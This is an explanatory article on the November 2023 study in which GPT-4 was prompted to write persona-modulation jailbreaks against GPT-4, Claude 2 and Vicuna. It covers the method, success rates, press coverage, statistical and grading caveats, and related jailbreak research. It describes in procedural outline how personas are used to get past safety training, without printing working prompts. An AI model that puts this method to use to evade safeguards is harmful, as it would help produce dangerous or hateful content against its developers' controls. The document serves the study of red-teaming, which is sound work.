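# Persona-modulation jailbreaks: the November 2023 study in which GPT-4 wrote prompts to jailbreak chatbots

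## What the researchers did and what they found

In November 2023, six researchers reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship language model, could write prompts that led chatbots to produce harmful text their developers had trained them to refuse. When the researchers tried these prompts on GPT-4 itself, the share of its answers that an automatic classifier labelled harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48%.

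The six researchers were Rusheb Shah, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, Soroush Pour, Arush Tagade, Stephen Casper and Javier Rando. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023) reports that they also tried the prompts on Anthropic's Claude 2 and on Vicuna, a freely available model that academic researchers had built by further training Meta's Llama. Both gave harmful answers far more often with the prompts than without them, and Claude 2 did so more often than GPT-4.

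### Safety training and jailbreaks

A large language model learns to write by training on vast amounts of text, some of it abusive, dangerous or criminal. Developers therefore train the model again on additional data to make it decline certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls this safety fine-tuning. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answers they prefer. Developers also write inputs meant to make the model fail and train it to handle them.

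This second round of training changes what a model is likely to answer but does not reliably remove what it learned in the first round. A model that declines to explain how to make a drug may still hold the relevant chemistry in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists separate techniques for removing knowledge, such as filtering the original data or suppressing particular knowledge afterwards, and warns that current suppression methods can be fragile.

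A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse or avoid. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose that presents a forbidden request as fiction, an order from an authority or part of a game, and the model answers a request it would have refused if asked directly. Looking for such inputs in order to find and fix weaknesses is called red-teaming.

Safety training makes the red-teamer's job harder. Anthropic's 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues) compared four types of model at three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. The other types, including a model that was only instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, showed no such trend. Red-teaming also took a lot of labour at the time, since people wrote the 38,961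 attacks in the study's dataset.

Writing a good jailbreak by hand is slow. The writer has to think of a framing, try it, read the answer and revise, and a framing that works for one subject may fail for the next. Developers also fix the weaknesses they hear about. The best-known hand-written jailbreak, DAN, circulated on the internet and had gone through eleven versions by the time of the November 2023 study. Shah and colleagues estimated that writing a persona-modulation jailbreak by hand takes one to four hours.

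Some existing automatic methods searched for a string of characters that would break a model's refusal. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* that most of these methods need access to the model's internal parameters, and that people often cannot make sense of the strings. A company that sells access to a chatbot keeps the model's parameters secret, so outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model text and read its answers. Producing many readable jailbreaks for a commercial chatbot therefore required another method.

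### Earlier attempts to automate the work

The idea of using one language model to find failures in another was by then almost two years old. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a DeepMind study, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot of 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to detect offensive language in the replies. Given one short instruction, the question-writing model produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. When the researchers trained it further, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, its success rate passed 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

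The 2023 study has the same three components as the study by Perez and colleagues: a model that writes prompts, a model that answers them and a classifier that labels the answers. But the DeepMind chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested was polite because of a hand-written text placed before each conversation, and they were mostly looking for ordinary questions that happened to produce bad answers. In the 2023 study, the prompts had to overcome the training that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had received to make them refuse harmful requests.

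Chao and colleagues had also used a language model to write jailbreaks. They posted their automatic method on 12 October 2023, about four weeks before the persona study came out. It needs only black-box access, and its prompts are in readable English, some of them built on role-play. Shah and colleagues cite that paper as well as the DeepMind one. Their study was early but not the first of its kind. Its contribution was to automate one technique, persona modulation, and to measure how well the resulting prompts worked on three chatbots across a long list of harms.

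### How the attack works

Chatbots are good at playing characters, such as a patient tutor or a villain in a novel, and developers want them to be. Persona modulation uses this ability against the model's safety training. An attacker steers the model into a specific character that is likely to go along with harmful requests, then makes the request to that character. A harmful answer then fits the character, though it would be out of place for the usual polite assistant.

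Before this study, people had to invent such characters themselves, one jailbreak at a time. Shah and colleagues gave the job to a prompt-writing model, which their paper calls the assistant and which was GPT-4 in all the main experiments. They then tried the prompts on a target model. In part of the study the target was also GPT-4, but in a separate conversation.

A person only has to choose a category of harm and give GPT-4 one prompt. That prompt is itself a jailbreak, since GPT-4 would not normally help anyone attack a chatbot. A shorter workshop paper, *Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues, 2023), describes it as a prompt that gets a language model to write jailbreaks for arbitrary topics, so nobody has to start again for each category. GPT-4 then writes a question that might elicit a harmful answer in that category, several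 personas that could be expected to answer it, and prompts meant to put a target model into each persona. The target receives one of these prompts together with the question, and answers.

GPT-4 writes the prompts before the target model receives anything. This is the main practical difference from the method of Chao and colleagues, in which the attacking model receives the target's reply to each attempt and uses it to revise the prompt. Because GPT-4 does not revise prompts that fail, the success rates are for first drafts. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was generally bad at writing these prompts.

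### The experiment

The researchers listed 43 categories of harm, from disinformation and academic cheating to theft, malware and support for terrorism. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one question, five personas and three prompts for each persona, which made 15 prompts per category and 645 in all. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so the researchers collected three answers to each prompt. This gave them 45 answers per category and 1,935 in all from each target model.

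As a baseline, the researchers put the same questions to the same models without any persona, collecting twenty answers to each question, or 860 per model. Since the models and questions are the same in both conditions, the gap between the two rates measures what the persona prompts add.

Together, the two conditions produced more than 8,000 answers from the three models. A language model classified the answers using a standard evaluation prompt that Feuillade-Montixi had devised earlier. The harmful completion rate is the share of answers that this classifier labelled harmful. All other answers count as harmless, including refusals, innocuous replies and some harmful answers that the classifier mislabelled.

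| Target model | Baseline (860 answers) | With persona prompts (1,935 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

Across all three models, the rate with persona prompts was 46.48%. One sentence in the body of the paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna. This is almost certainly a slip, because the abstract, the introduction and the detailed table all give 61% for Claude 2 and 36% for Vicuna.

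The rows for Claude 2 and Vicuna are evidence for transfer, which means that prompts made with one model also work on another. GPT-4 wrote every prompt, yet the highest rate was for Claude 2, so the prompts did not depend on any special knowledge GPT-4 had of its own defences. Anthropic could not have changed the result by training Claude 2 never to write jailbreaks, because OpenAI's model wrote them.

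In the abstract of their workshop paper, Shah and colleagues call the prompts "fully transferable" to other leading models. That is a little strong, because Vicuna's rate is more than six percentage points below GPT-4's, and overall rates cannot show whether the same prompts succeeded on all three models or different prompts succeeded on each. In the longer paper, they write only that the prompts "also transfer" and give the rates.

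### Cost and time

The attack was cheap. On 7 November 2023, Pour, Shah and colleagues (2023) announced the study on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They said that developing fifteen jailbreaks, the number of prompts for one category, cost less than two dollars and took less than ten minutes. The paper gives the cost as less than three dollars per attack, which is consistent with the post if "attack" means a whole run on one category and not a single prompt. On that reading, an attacker could have produced prompts for all 43 categories for less than $130.

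Jailbreaking the best-defended systems has since become slower and harder. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two systems released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards with a jailbreak that was already public. The other system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse, and AISI found much less progress in other areas.

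In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found no jailbreak that worked reliably against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

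These sums and the two dollars from 2023 cover different things, so comparing them would not show a trend. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and its price includes the cost of finding one that does. The two dollars paid for fifteen prompts, whether or not they worked.

### The human-assisted attack

All the rates so far come from the fully automatic procedure. Shah and colleagues also describe a semi-automated variant, in which GPT-4 still drafts the material but a person can edit it before it goes to the target and continue the conversation after the first answer. In the automatic experiment, each attempt ended with one unedited question from GPT-4 and one answer from the target. In the semi-automated variant, a person who gets a vague answer can ask for the missing details.

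The researchers estimate that a human-assisted attack takes 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for a jailbreak written entirely by hand. By these estimates, GPT-4's help was substantial, shortening the work by between half an hour and nearly four hours. But the researchers did not measure how often human-assisted attacks succeed. They present a few conversations chosen because the attacks worked, with the dangerous details removed, and do not report how many attempts failed.

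The study's most alarming outputs came from this variant, in conversations where a person was pressing for them. They were instructions for making methamphetamine, building a bomb and laundering money. In their abstract, Shah and colleagues give these three examples directly before the 42.5% success rate of the automated attacks. That rate comes from 43 questions that GPT-4 wrote without human editing, so it is not the rate at which GPT-4 produced bomb instructions.

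### Disclosure and publication

Before publishing, the researchers informed the organisations behind the three models so they could start on fixes. They planned to try the same prompts on later versions of the models. They withheld the prompts and the finer details of how they made them. They reasoned that other researchers needed to know that the weakness existed and roughly how it worked, but that a full description would have let anyone repeat the attack. Because of this, nobody outside the group can rerun the experiment exactly, and the published rates rest on the researchers' own measurements.

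The project began at ARENA, a training programme for people who want to do technical work on AI safety, which supported it at the start and brought many of the authors together. In their forum post, Pour and colleagues credit their co-author Feuillade-Montixi with the "model psychology" and prompt-writing methods that underlie persona modulation, and say the group automated these methods and applied them on a larger scale. Feuillade-Montixi's forum profile mentions a place on SERI MATS, a research training scheme; a period at ARC Evals (now METR), which tests what AI models can do; and independent red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed two of the three models that the study attacked.

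The workshop paper was a poster in a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference. It has five authors, not including Casper. At least one index of conference papers lists this version under the longer paper's title, also with five authors, so references to what is essentially one study can differ in both title and authorship.

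## How the press reported the study

In late November and early December 2023, news sites presented the study as a story about one machine talking another into breaking its rules. Chris Stokel-Walker's Scientific American article, *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, gave a more serious version, in which a machine had taken over the work of attacking chatbots. People had been jailbreaking chatbots since the public first got access to them. Developers raced to fix each method that became known, and attackers then needed time to invent another. A model that writes jailbreaks removes most of that delay.

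The experiment partly supports this account. From one starting prompt, GPT-4 wrote jailbreaks that drew at least one harmful answer in 42 of the 43 categories. But somebody had to write that starting prompt, and the researchers' figures for time and cost do not include that work. The researchers also tested only one version of each model, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-4 would keep producing working jailbreaks as developers fixed the models.

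### From DailyAI to Slashdot

DailyAI's *Study reveals new techniques for jailbreaking language models* (2023) came out on 25 November, 18 days after the researchers announced their work. It explains the procedure step by step. The text, though not the headline, gives the 185-fold increase and the two rates it is based on. The article also lists xenophobia, sexism and political disinformation as the subjects on which the attack worked especially well.

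In its walkthrough, DailyAI says the attacking model begins by choosing a category of harm, a job the researchers did when they drew up the list of 43 categories by hand. DailyAI also describes the attacking model as "speaking" to its target, though it puts the verb in quotation marks.

DailyAI quotes two people without saying where they made their remarks. One is Tagade, a co-author of the study, who offers an explanation of why personas work. The article gives only his surname and doesn't say who he is, so the quotations probably come from an earlier article that introduced him.

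Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London said the research creates no new problems but "certainly streamlines attacks against AI models". Li also compared language models to drugs, whose side effects people need to control, and thought the risks had to be balanced against large benefits.

Li was right that the weakness was old. People had been writing persona jailbreaks by hand, and the models could already produce the harmful text. But by using the word "streamlines", Li conceded an important change. If developers protect a chatbot by fixing jailbreaks as they hear of them, how well this works depends on how quickly attackers can write new ones. Making an old weakness much easier to exploit can therefore create a new problem for defenders.

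Scientific American followed with the fullest report in early December. In it, Stokel-Walker quoted Pour, Shah and an outside expert, and he asked the developers of the three models for comment. Pour said the team wanted to show that such attacks were possible and to make the public aware of the risks. Shah was more guarded, and thought the attacks mainly show that models can be made to say things their developers do not want.

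The article gives the success rates for all three models but omits the baselines and the 185-fold figure. Omitting the baselines did little harm because all three were below 1.5%, so a reader who assumed that the models almost never gave harmful answers to the plain questions would have been right.

On 7 December Slashdot, a technology news site where readers discuss each item, posted *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*. The post consists mostly of paragraphs copied from Scientific American. It kept Shah's cautious remark but dropped the outside expert and the companies' responses. In the one sentence it added at the top, Slashdot said the researchers got chatbots to "teach other chatbots how to bypass built-in restrictions".

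Many commenters were unimpressed, and several pointed out that anyone can find explosives and drug chemistry in Wikipedia or a library book. Others speculated about what chatbots might do to each other. One asked, in a comment that the site's rating system marked "Insightful", whether language models would soon go beyond "freeing" one another and create new models with no guardrails. Nothing in the study suggests this, but the question is understandable after reading that chatbots teach each other to escape their restrictions.

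### Katell's doubt and the companies' responses

The outside expert in Scientific American's article was Mike Katell, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in England. He thought developers should have learned from Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users easily manipulated into making racist and sexist statements. He considered such systems very hard to control, particularly because they learn from everything on the internet, both good and nasty.

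Katell accepted that companies were working hard on safety, but expected that "at least a few will probably tire of the effort". This is a prediction about business incentives, which an experiment on three chatbots could not confirm or refute.

Later evidence on Katell's claim is mixed. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, describes research in which ordinary human persuasion still got models to answer requests they were designed to reject. The effects were markedly weaker than in the same researchers' earlier tests of older models, which is hard to explain if the whole industry had stopped trying. But in FAR.AI's 2026 tests, two leading models were easy to jailbreak and two others resisted, which suggests that defences vary widely between companies. That roughly fits Katell's claim, since he spoke only of "a few" companies, although a company with weak defences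 may have tried and failed to build better ones.

OpenAI declined to comment on the study, and Anthropic and the Vicuna team had not replied when Scientific American published its article. The researchers had told all three organisations about the findings in advance.

Companies had said more in the summer. In July, Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had found an automatic way to jailbreak the leading chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave him statements. Anthropic's interim head of policy said the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that there was "more work to be done", and OpenAI's spokeswoman said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. None of these statements committed a company to a particular fix, so the silence in December mattered less than it might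 seem, because readers could not learn in either case whether the attack still worked.

### Scientific American's account and the paper

Scientific American's opening paragraph mentions advice on making methamphetamine, building a bomb and laundering money. These examples came from the human-assisted attack. Two paragraphs later, the article gives success rates for the "automated attack techniques", which are those of the fully automatic attack. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that GPT-4 gave out bomb instructions in 42.5% of attempts.

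The pairing Stokel-Walker used is also in the abstract by Shah and colleagues. They explain later in the paper that they took some subjects for the human-assisted examples from categories where the automatic attack had been less effective, and others from dangerous requests that OpenAI had published to show GPT-4 refusing them.

None of the 43 categories is specifically about making bombs. The closest is support for terrorist activities, where the automatic attack's results were also far below the average. The classifier labelled four of GPT-4's 45 answers in that category harmful, or 8.89%.

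Scientific American also reported that asking AI to devise the attacks "can speed the process up by a factor of 25". Shah and colleagues give this figure for the human-assisted attack and qualify it with "up to". They estimate that a handwritten jailbreak takes one to four hours and a human-assisted one 10 to 30 minutes. The speedup is about 25 times (strictly, 24) only if the slowest handwritten jailbreak is compared with the fastest assisted one. Comparing the two fastest times gives a factor of six, and comparing the two slowest gives a factor of eight. The researchers estimated these times from their own work and did not run a timed trial.

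Scientific American's figure of 25 times is much too low for the fully automatic attack, in which GPT-4 works alone. Shah and colleagues say this attack runs in seconds, and even if it took a minute, it would be 60 times faster than the quickest handwritten one. They add that the speed comes "at the cost of performance". Scientific American's sentence also leaves out the person who makes the slower attack stronger.

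GPT-4 had finished writing the prompts before any target model received one, so the models did not converse. The article's subheading, however, says that AI chatbots "convince other chatbots" to give criminal instructions, and its first paragraph refers to AIs that "trick each other".

For GPT-4 and Vicuna, the researchers put the persona in the system prompt instead of a message. The system prompt is a separate block of instructions that developers use to set a chatbot's behaviour before the user's first message. Claude 2 had no system prompt at the time, so the researchers included the persona with the user's text. The word "convince" would better suit the method of Chao and colleagues, in which the attacking model reads each reply and tries again.

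The choice of verb matters because people decided which harms to pursue, wrote the prompt that jailbroke GPT-4 and ran every test. A reader who pictures chatbots jailbreaking each other unprompted will worry about what they might start doing on their own, but the experiment was about how cheaply a person could use one model to attack another. Slashdot's "teach" is even less accurate. The target models learned nothing, because a prompt does not change a model's parameters. A new conversation without the persona would have started with the usual assistant.

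The coverage also got a good deal right. Scientific American's headline is accurate. The researchers had to jailbreak GPT-4 before it would help, and its prompts then jailbroke other chatbots, though the 42.5% rate comes from GPT-4 attacking another copy of itself. The article gives the correct rates for Claude 2 and Vicuna, which one sentence in the paper swaps. It also says that the study was a preprint, a paper posted before formal review. Both Scientific American and DailyAI explain clearly that the attack exploits a chatbot's ability to play characters, but neither mentions that a language model decided which answers counted as harmful.

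### Masterkey and the timing of the news

Automated jailbreaking had been in the news before. In July, Metz described attacks made by a program that searched for strings of characters. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers behind the program, told him that an attacker could produce as many of these attacks as they liked in a short time. The November study was new to newspaper readers because the attacker could be a chatbot writing in plain English.

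Within weeks, the press covered different research with much the same theme as Scientific American's report. In *Using chatbots against themselves to 'jailbreak' each other* (2023), Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore announced on 28 December that its computer scientists had trained a model, Masterkey, to write jailbreaks for other chatbots. On the same day, Whitwam (2023) wrote on the technology site ExtremeTech, in *Researchers Create Chatbot that Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, that Masterkey had made ChatGPT and Google's Bard "turn evil".

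Vice's *This AI Chatbot is Trained to Jailbreak Other Chatbots* used a picture of two robots having coffee, one of them pitching a business opportunity to the other. The picture conflicts with Vice's explanation, towards the end of the article, that chatbots do not really understand the prompts they receive and only predict the next word.

The word "trained" matters because the NTU team had trained a model to jailbreak chatbots, while Shah and colleagues used GPT-4 as OpenAI supplied it and needed only a prompt. The headlines hardly distinguish the two studies, and the press covered the later one first. *MasterKey* (2023), the paper behind the December announcement, had first appeared on 16 July, nearly four months before the persona study.

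Vice reported that the Masterkey researchers had told the affected companies about their findings. The researchers said the companies had since patched their chatbots, although OpenAI and others did not explain what they had changed. One researcher noticed that ChatGPT, which used to tell users why it could not answer a malicious prompt, now refused without explanation. DailyAI, Scientific American and Slashdot reported no such fix for persona modulation.

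## How much the 185-fold figure shows

Shah and colleagues report a 185-fold increase, which is 42.48% divided by 0.23%. The division is correct, but the multiple is far less certain than it looks, and it is weak evidence of how dangerous the answers were.

### Two harmful answers out of 860

The baseline rate of 0.23% is two harmful answers out of 860, and the 42.48% rate with persona modulation is 822 out of 1,935. These counts are inferred from the percentages, but no other whole numbers give the same rounded percentages. The 185-fold figure therefore depends on just two baseline answers. If the classifier had labelled one more baseline answer harmful, the increase would have been about 122-fold, and with one fewer, about 365-fold.

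A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. For two harmful answers in 860, the exact interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.84%. Dividing 42.48% by each end gives a multiple between about 50 and about 1,500. This range is only a guide, because the calculation assumes 860 independent answers, but the answers came from only 43 questions, and both harmful ones may have come from the same question.

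This problem also affects the rate with persona prompts, but less severely. GPT-4's answers were harmful every time in two categories, cult behaviour and ableism, and never in six others. Treating each category as a single observation gives an interval of roughly 32% to 53% for the overall rate. The bottom of that range is still nearly forty times the top of the baseline range, so chance does not plausibly explain the effect.

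The multiple is also a poor way to rank the models. Claude 2 gave harmful answers most often of the three, but its rate rose only 44-fold, compared with 156-fold for Vicuna and 185-fold for GPT-4, because its baseline was higher. The rise in percentage points is a better measure because one or two baseline answers hardly change it. That rise was 59.63 points for Claude 2, 42.25 for GPT-4 and 35.69 for Vicuna. Shah and colleagues report these figures, but not in their abstract.

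The researchers were stricter than many others in one respect, because they counted every answer, while some studies count a question as a success if any of many attempts works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this matters. They asked a Llama 2 chatbot 160 supposedly harmful questions fifty times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the questions. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one attempt per question.

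If a question counted as a success whenever it drew at least one harmful answer, GPT-4's rate with persona prompts would be 86% (37 of 43 questions) rather than 42.48%. The paper's claim of success in 42 of 43 categories uses this looser standard, with 135 attempts per category across the three models.

### Mild questions

Many of the questions were mild, so GPT-4 may have refused very few of them, even though the baseline rate of harmful answers was only 0.23%. The sexism question was about the roles of men and women in society, and the academic cheating question was about getting ahead in one's studies quickly. An ordinary assistant can answer both helpfully and harmlessly, and such answers count the same as refusals.

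Shah and colleagues say the model would decline their questions by default, but several of their examples do not fit that description. In those examples, the harmful part of the request was in the persona prompt, so removing the persona for the baseline also removed the harmful request. A stricter control would have asked GPT-4 directly for sexist text, say, without a persona, and counted the refusals. Without that control, the gap between the two rates shows how much the persona prompts changed the answers, but not how often they got GPT-4 to comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

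RogerDearnaley gave a similarly deflating summary of the method in a comment on Shah and colleagues' forum post. He said that if you ask a model in enough different ways what an unreasonable person would say about something bad, it will often answer.

The researchers have a good reply to part of this. They found that the leading models generally refused to take on such personas, before they even reached the question. But the researchers do not report how often these refusals happened, so how much of an obstacle they were is unknown.

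The researchers also concede that some questions missed the intended harm. For the genocide category, GPT-4 wrote a question about population control methods, which need not have anything to do with genocide. They blame GPT-4's safeguards, which kept it from writing very explicit questions. Off-target questions probably lowered the rate of harmful answers under persona modulation. In the genocide category, only one of GPT-4's 45 answers counted as harmful.

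Other studies have had the same problem. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that test questions written by language models were often repetitive, unanswerable or not really forbidden. One collection included a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discusses. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten questions on political activities from the set of 160 and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Mild questions raised the baseline in that set, because the judge counted cooperative answers as successes, but kept it low in the persona study, because the classifier checked for harmful content and detected almost none.

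### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 wrote the prompts, produced a third of the answers and graded all of them. For each answer, the researchers gave GPT-4 the text and the category of harm, but not the question, and asked whether the text contained harmful content related to that category.

To check GPT-4's grading, the researchers labelled 300 randomly chosen answers themselves, 120 as harmful and 180 as harmless. Of the answers GPT-4 classified as harmful, 91% were harmful according to the researchers (its precision). It identified 66% of the answers they considered harmful (its recall), missing about 41 of the 120, and wrongly flagged about 8 harmless ones.

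GPT-4 missed about five harmful answers for every harmless one it flagged, so the true rate was probably higher than the reported 42.48%, which is why Shah and colleagues call their result a lower bound. A rough correction multiplies the reported rate by 0.91 to remove the false alarms and divides it by 0.66 to restore the missed answers, giving about 59%.

The correction assumes that GPT-4 graded its own persona answers as accurately as it graded the 300 answers, which came from all three models, with and without personas. But its accuracy clearly varied. It raised eight false alarms among 180 harmless answers, a rate of 4.4%. At that rate, it would have raised about 38 in GPT-4's baseline alone, but it raised at most two. The false alarms must have been concentrated elsewhere, probably among the persona answers, where even a harmless reply may sound sinister.

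*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against 6,442 human-labelled answers and found that the judges often inflate success rates. Its correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision alone, which would lower GPT-4's figure to 38.7%. That correction is too severe for a judge that misses a third of the harmful answers, because it removes false positives without adding back the harmful answers the judge missed.

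Comparisons between the chatbots are more doubtful than the overall result. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge makes more false alarms on the first system and more misses on the second, the measured rates of harmful output can be 60% for the first and 46% for the second. The researchers also cite a case in which automatic judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1, a later version of Claude 2, for harmful behaviour.

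Shah and colleagues pooled the three models' results when they checked the judge, so they cannot rule out a similar error. Vicuna's rate was less than seven points below GPT-4's, and grading errors that differed between the two models could easily produce that gap. Claude 2's rate was 18.5 points above GPT-4's, which is harder to explain that way.

However, the 2023 researchers did check their judge and publish the results. In 2026, Gao was still urging researchers to report a judge's precision and recall on a sample labelled by people (*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*).

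Souly and colleagues tested the same kind of evaluation prompt and found that it overrated jailbreaks. They had people score 1,361 answers from several models, from 0 to 1, by how much each would help someone with a harmful aim. The automatic scores were on average 0.232 higher. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the two studies graded different things. Shah and colleagues asked whether an answer contained harmful content, and GPT-4 undercounted the answers that did. Souly and colleagues asked how useful an answer was to an attacker, which the evaluation prompt overestimated. Their test covered 17 other jailbreaks, so subtracting 0.232 from the persona study's rate would be wrong.

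### Opinions and instructions

The distinction between harmful and useful completions matters because persona modulation worked best at getting models to express attitudes. The table gives the harmful completion rate for eight of the 43 categories.

| Category | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | 97.8% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 96.3% |
| Sexism | 82.2% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 80.7% |
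| Tax evasion | 77.8% | 53.3% | 71.1% | 67.4% |
| Violence | 31.1% | 68.9% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Illegal hacking | 13.3% | 48.9% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Identity theft | 4.4% | 33.3% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Malware | 13.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Theft | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Writing a xenophobic speech takes no special knowledge, and the text is objectionable whether or not anything in it is true, whereas malware has to work to do harm. A sceptic can fairly say that much of the 46.48% average comes from prejudice and propaganda, which are already common on the internet.

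The pattern has exceptions. Insider trading scored 71.1% and human trafficking 63.7%, while harassment and bullying, which need no expertise, scored 25.9%. Because each category had a single question, a low rate may be due more to a badly chosen question than to strong safeguards on that subject.

A high rate of harmful answers about a crime does not show that the answers would help anyone commit it. The classifier could label an answer harmful because it approved of tax evasion, even if it did not explain how to get away with it. The researchers did black out some passages in one published answer on trafficking, so they evidently thought parts of it were sensitive.

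A commenter on the researchers' announcement asked whether anyone qualified had checked the drug and bomb instructions, and whether the same effort spent searching the web would have found equally good ones. The commenter had tested small open models and found them clearly less useful than Wikipedia on these subjects, but acknowledged that GPT-4, which is far larger, might contain more information.

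Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier does not measure how hard the information is to find with a search engine, so it cannot settle this question. They add that real harm also depends on whether a harmful activity can be automated, as with misinformation. The potential for automation is the best argument for taking the high-scoring categories seriously. One piece of propaganda adds little to what is already online, but automatically producing many pieces tailored to different audiences might add a lot. The study did not test whether such text would persuade anyone. Shah's guarded remark to Scientific American about making models say unwanted things fairly describes what the study measured.

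The researchers also left off providers' optional moderation filters to imitate an attacker. That choice is reasonable for an attacker with direct access to a model, but a company that runs a public chatbot can turn a filter on for its users. It is unclear how much a filter would have helped. When Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's filter to grade jailbreaks, it missed many answers that people considered at least partly harmful.

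### Grading jailbreaks by usefulness

Souly and colleagues designed their own grader, StrongREJECT, to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, so a cooperative but empty answer also scores close to zero. An earlier study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the beginning of what looked like bomb instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full answers and found nothing usable in them.

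They also found that the jailbreaks that were most effective at getting models to comply tended to make the answers worse. To separate the two effects, they tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would comply without a jailbreak, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak.

Judging dangerous instructions takes expertise. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using mathematics and biosecurity questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse the questions, jailbroke the models and marked their answers. The "tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under the jailbreak. It reached 92% in mathematics, and the method of Chao and colleagues was among those that reduced accuracy most. But adding system prompt instructions that told the model to answer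 hardly reduced accuracy at all.

Souly and colleagues had ranked Chao and colleagues' method among the most effective jailbreaks. The tasks may explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues had chosen questions that a moderately capable model could answer, whereas one wrong step in a calculation makes the answer wrong.

Neither group tested persona modulation, which could plausibly reduce a model's accuracy a little or a lot. It leaves the question in plain English, which should preserve accuracy, but a model playing a reckless character may also be careless with facts.

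*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes judging harmful answers by their accuracy and substance. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues split each answer into steps, looked for evidence on the web and checked whether the steps were in a workable order. They tested samples of answers that four public collections had counted as successful jailbreaks. They rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers in three of the collections and none in the fourth.

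The samples had only 49 to 77 answers each, and nobody independently settled the disagreements. The method is also still too generous, since it accepted 42% of a separate set of answers in which models deliberately gave false information.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on two sets of answers. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other, and StrongREJECT came second on both. Graders that asked a general-purpose model for one overall verdict did worse. Shah and colleagues also relied on a single verdict, though Mu did not test their prompt.

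The newer graders are best suited to instructions, and nearly 95% of the requests that Wu and colleagues classified asked for a procedure. A xenophobic speech has no steps to verify, so in the persona study a check for correctness would be most useful for the crimes in the lower half of the category list and of almost no use for the prejudices at the top.

Even for instructions, correctness is not always the right test. Wu and colleagues note that a model should refuse some requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon, whatever the quality of its answer. A wrong answer to such a request is useless to the attacker but still a failure of the model's safety training, which Shah and colleagues set out to test.

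## Whether role-playing is a lasting weakness, and whether stronger models make it worse

Shah and colleagues thought developers could reduce the weakness but probably never remove it, because playing characters is central to how language models work. They also expected more capable models to write better attacks. Success rates on three chatbots from 2023 were not enough to settle either conclusion.

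### The argument that the weakness is built in

Pour told Scientific American that taking on personas "is a very core thing that these models do". If so, developers would struggle to train a chatbot not to play harmful characters without making it worse at playing harmless ones. Shah thought eliminating the weakness was "probably unrealistic", and that the useful question was how close developers could get. Shah and colleagues also cite Wolf and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that persona modulation may persist because of fundamental limits on alignment.

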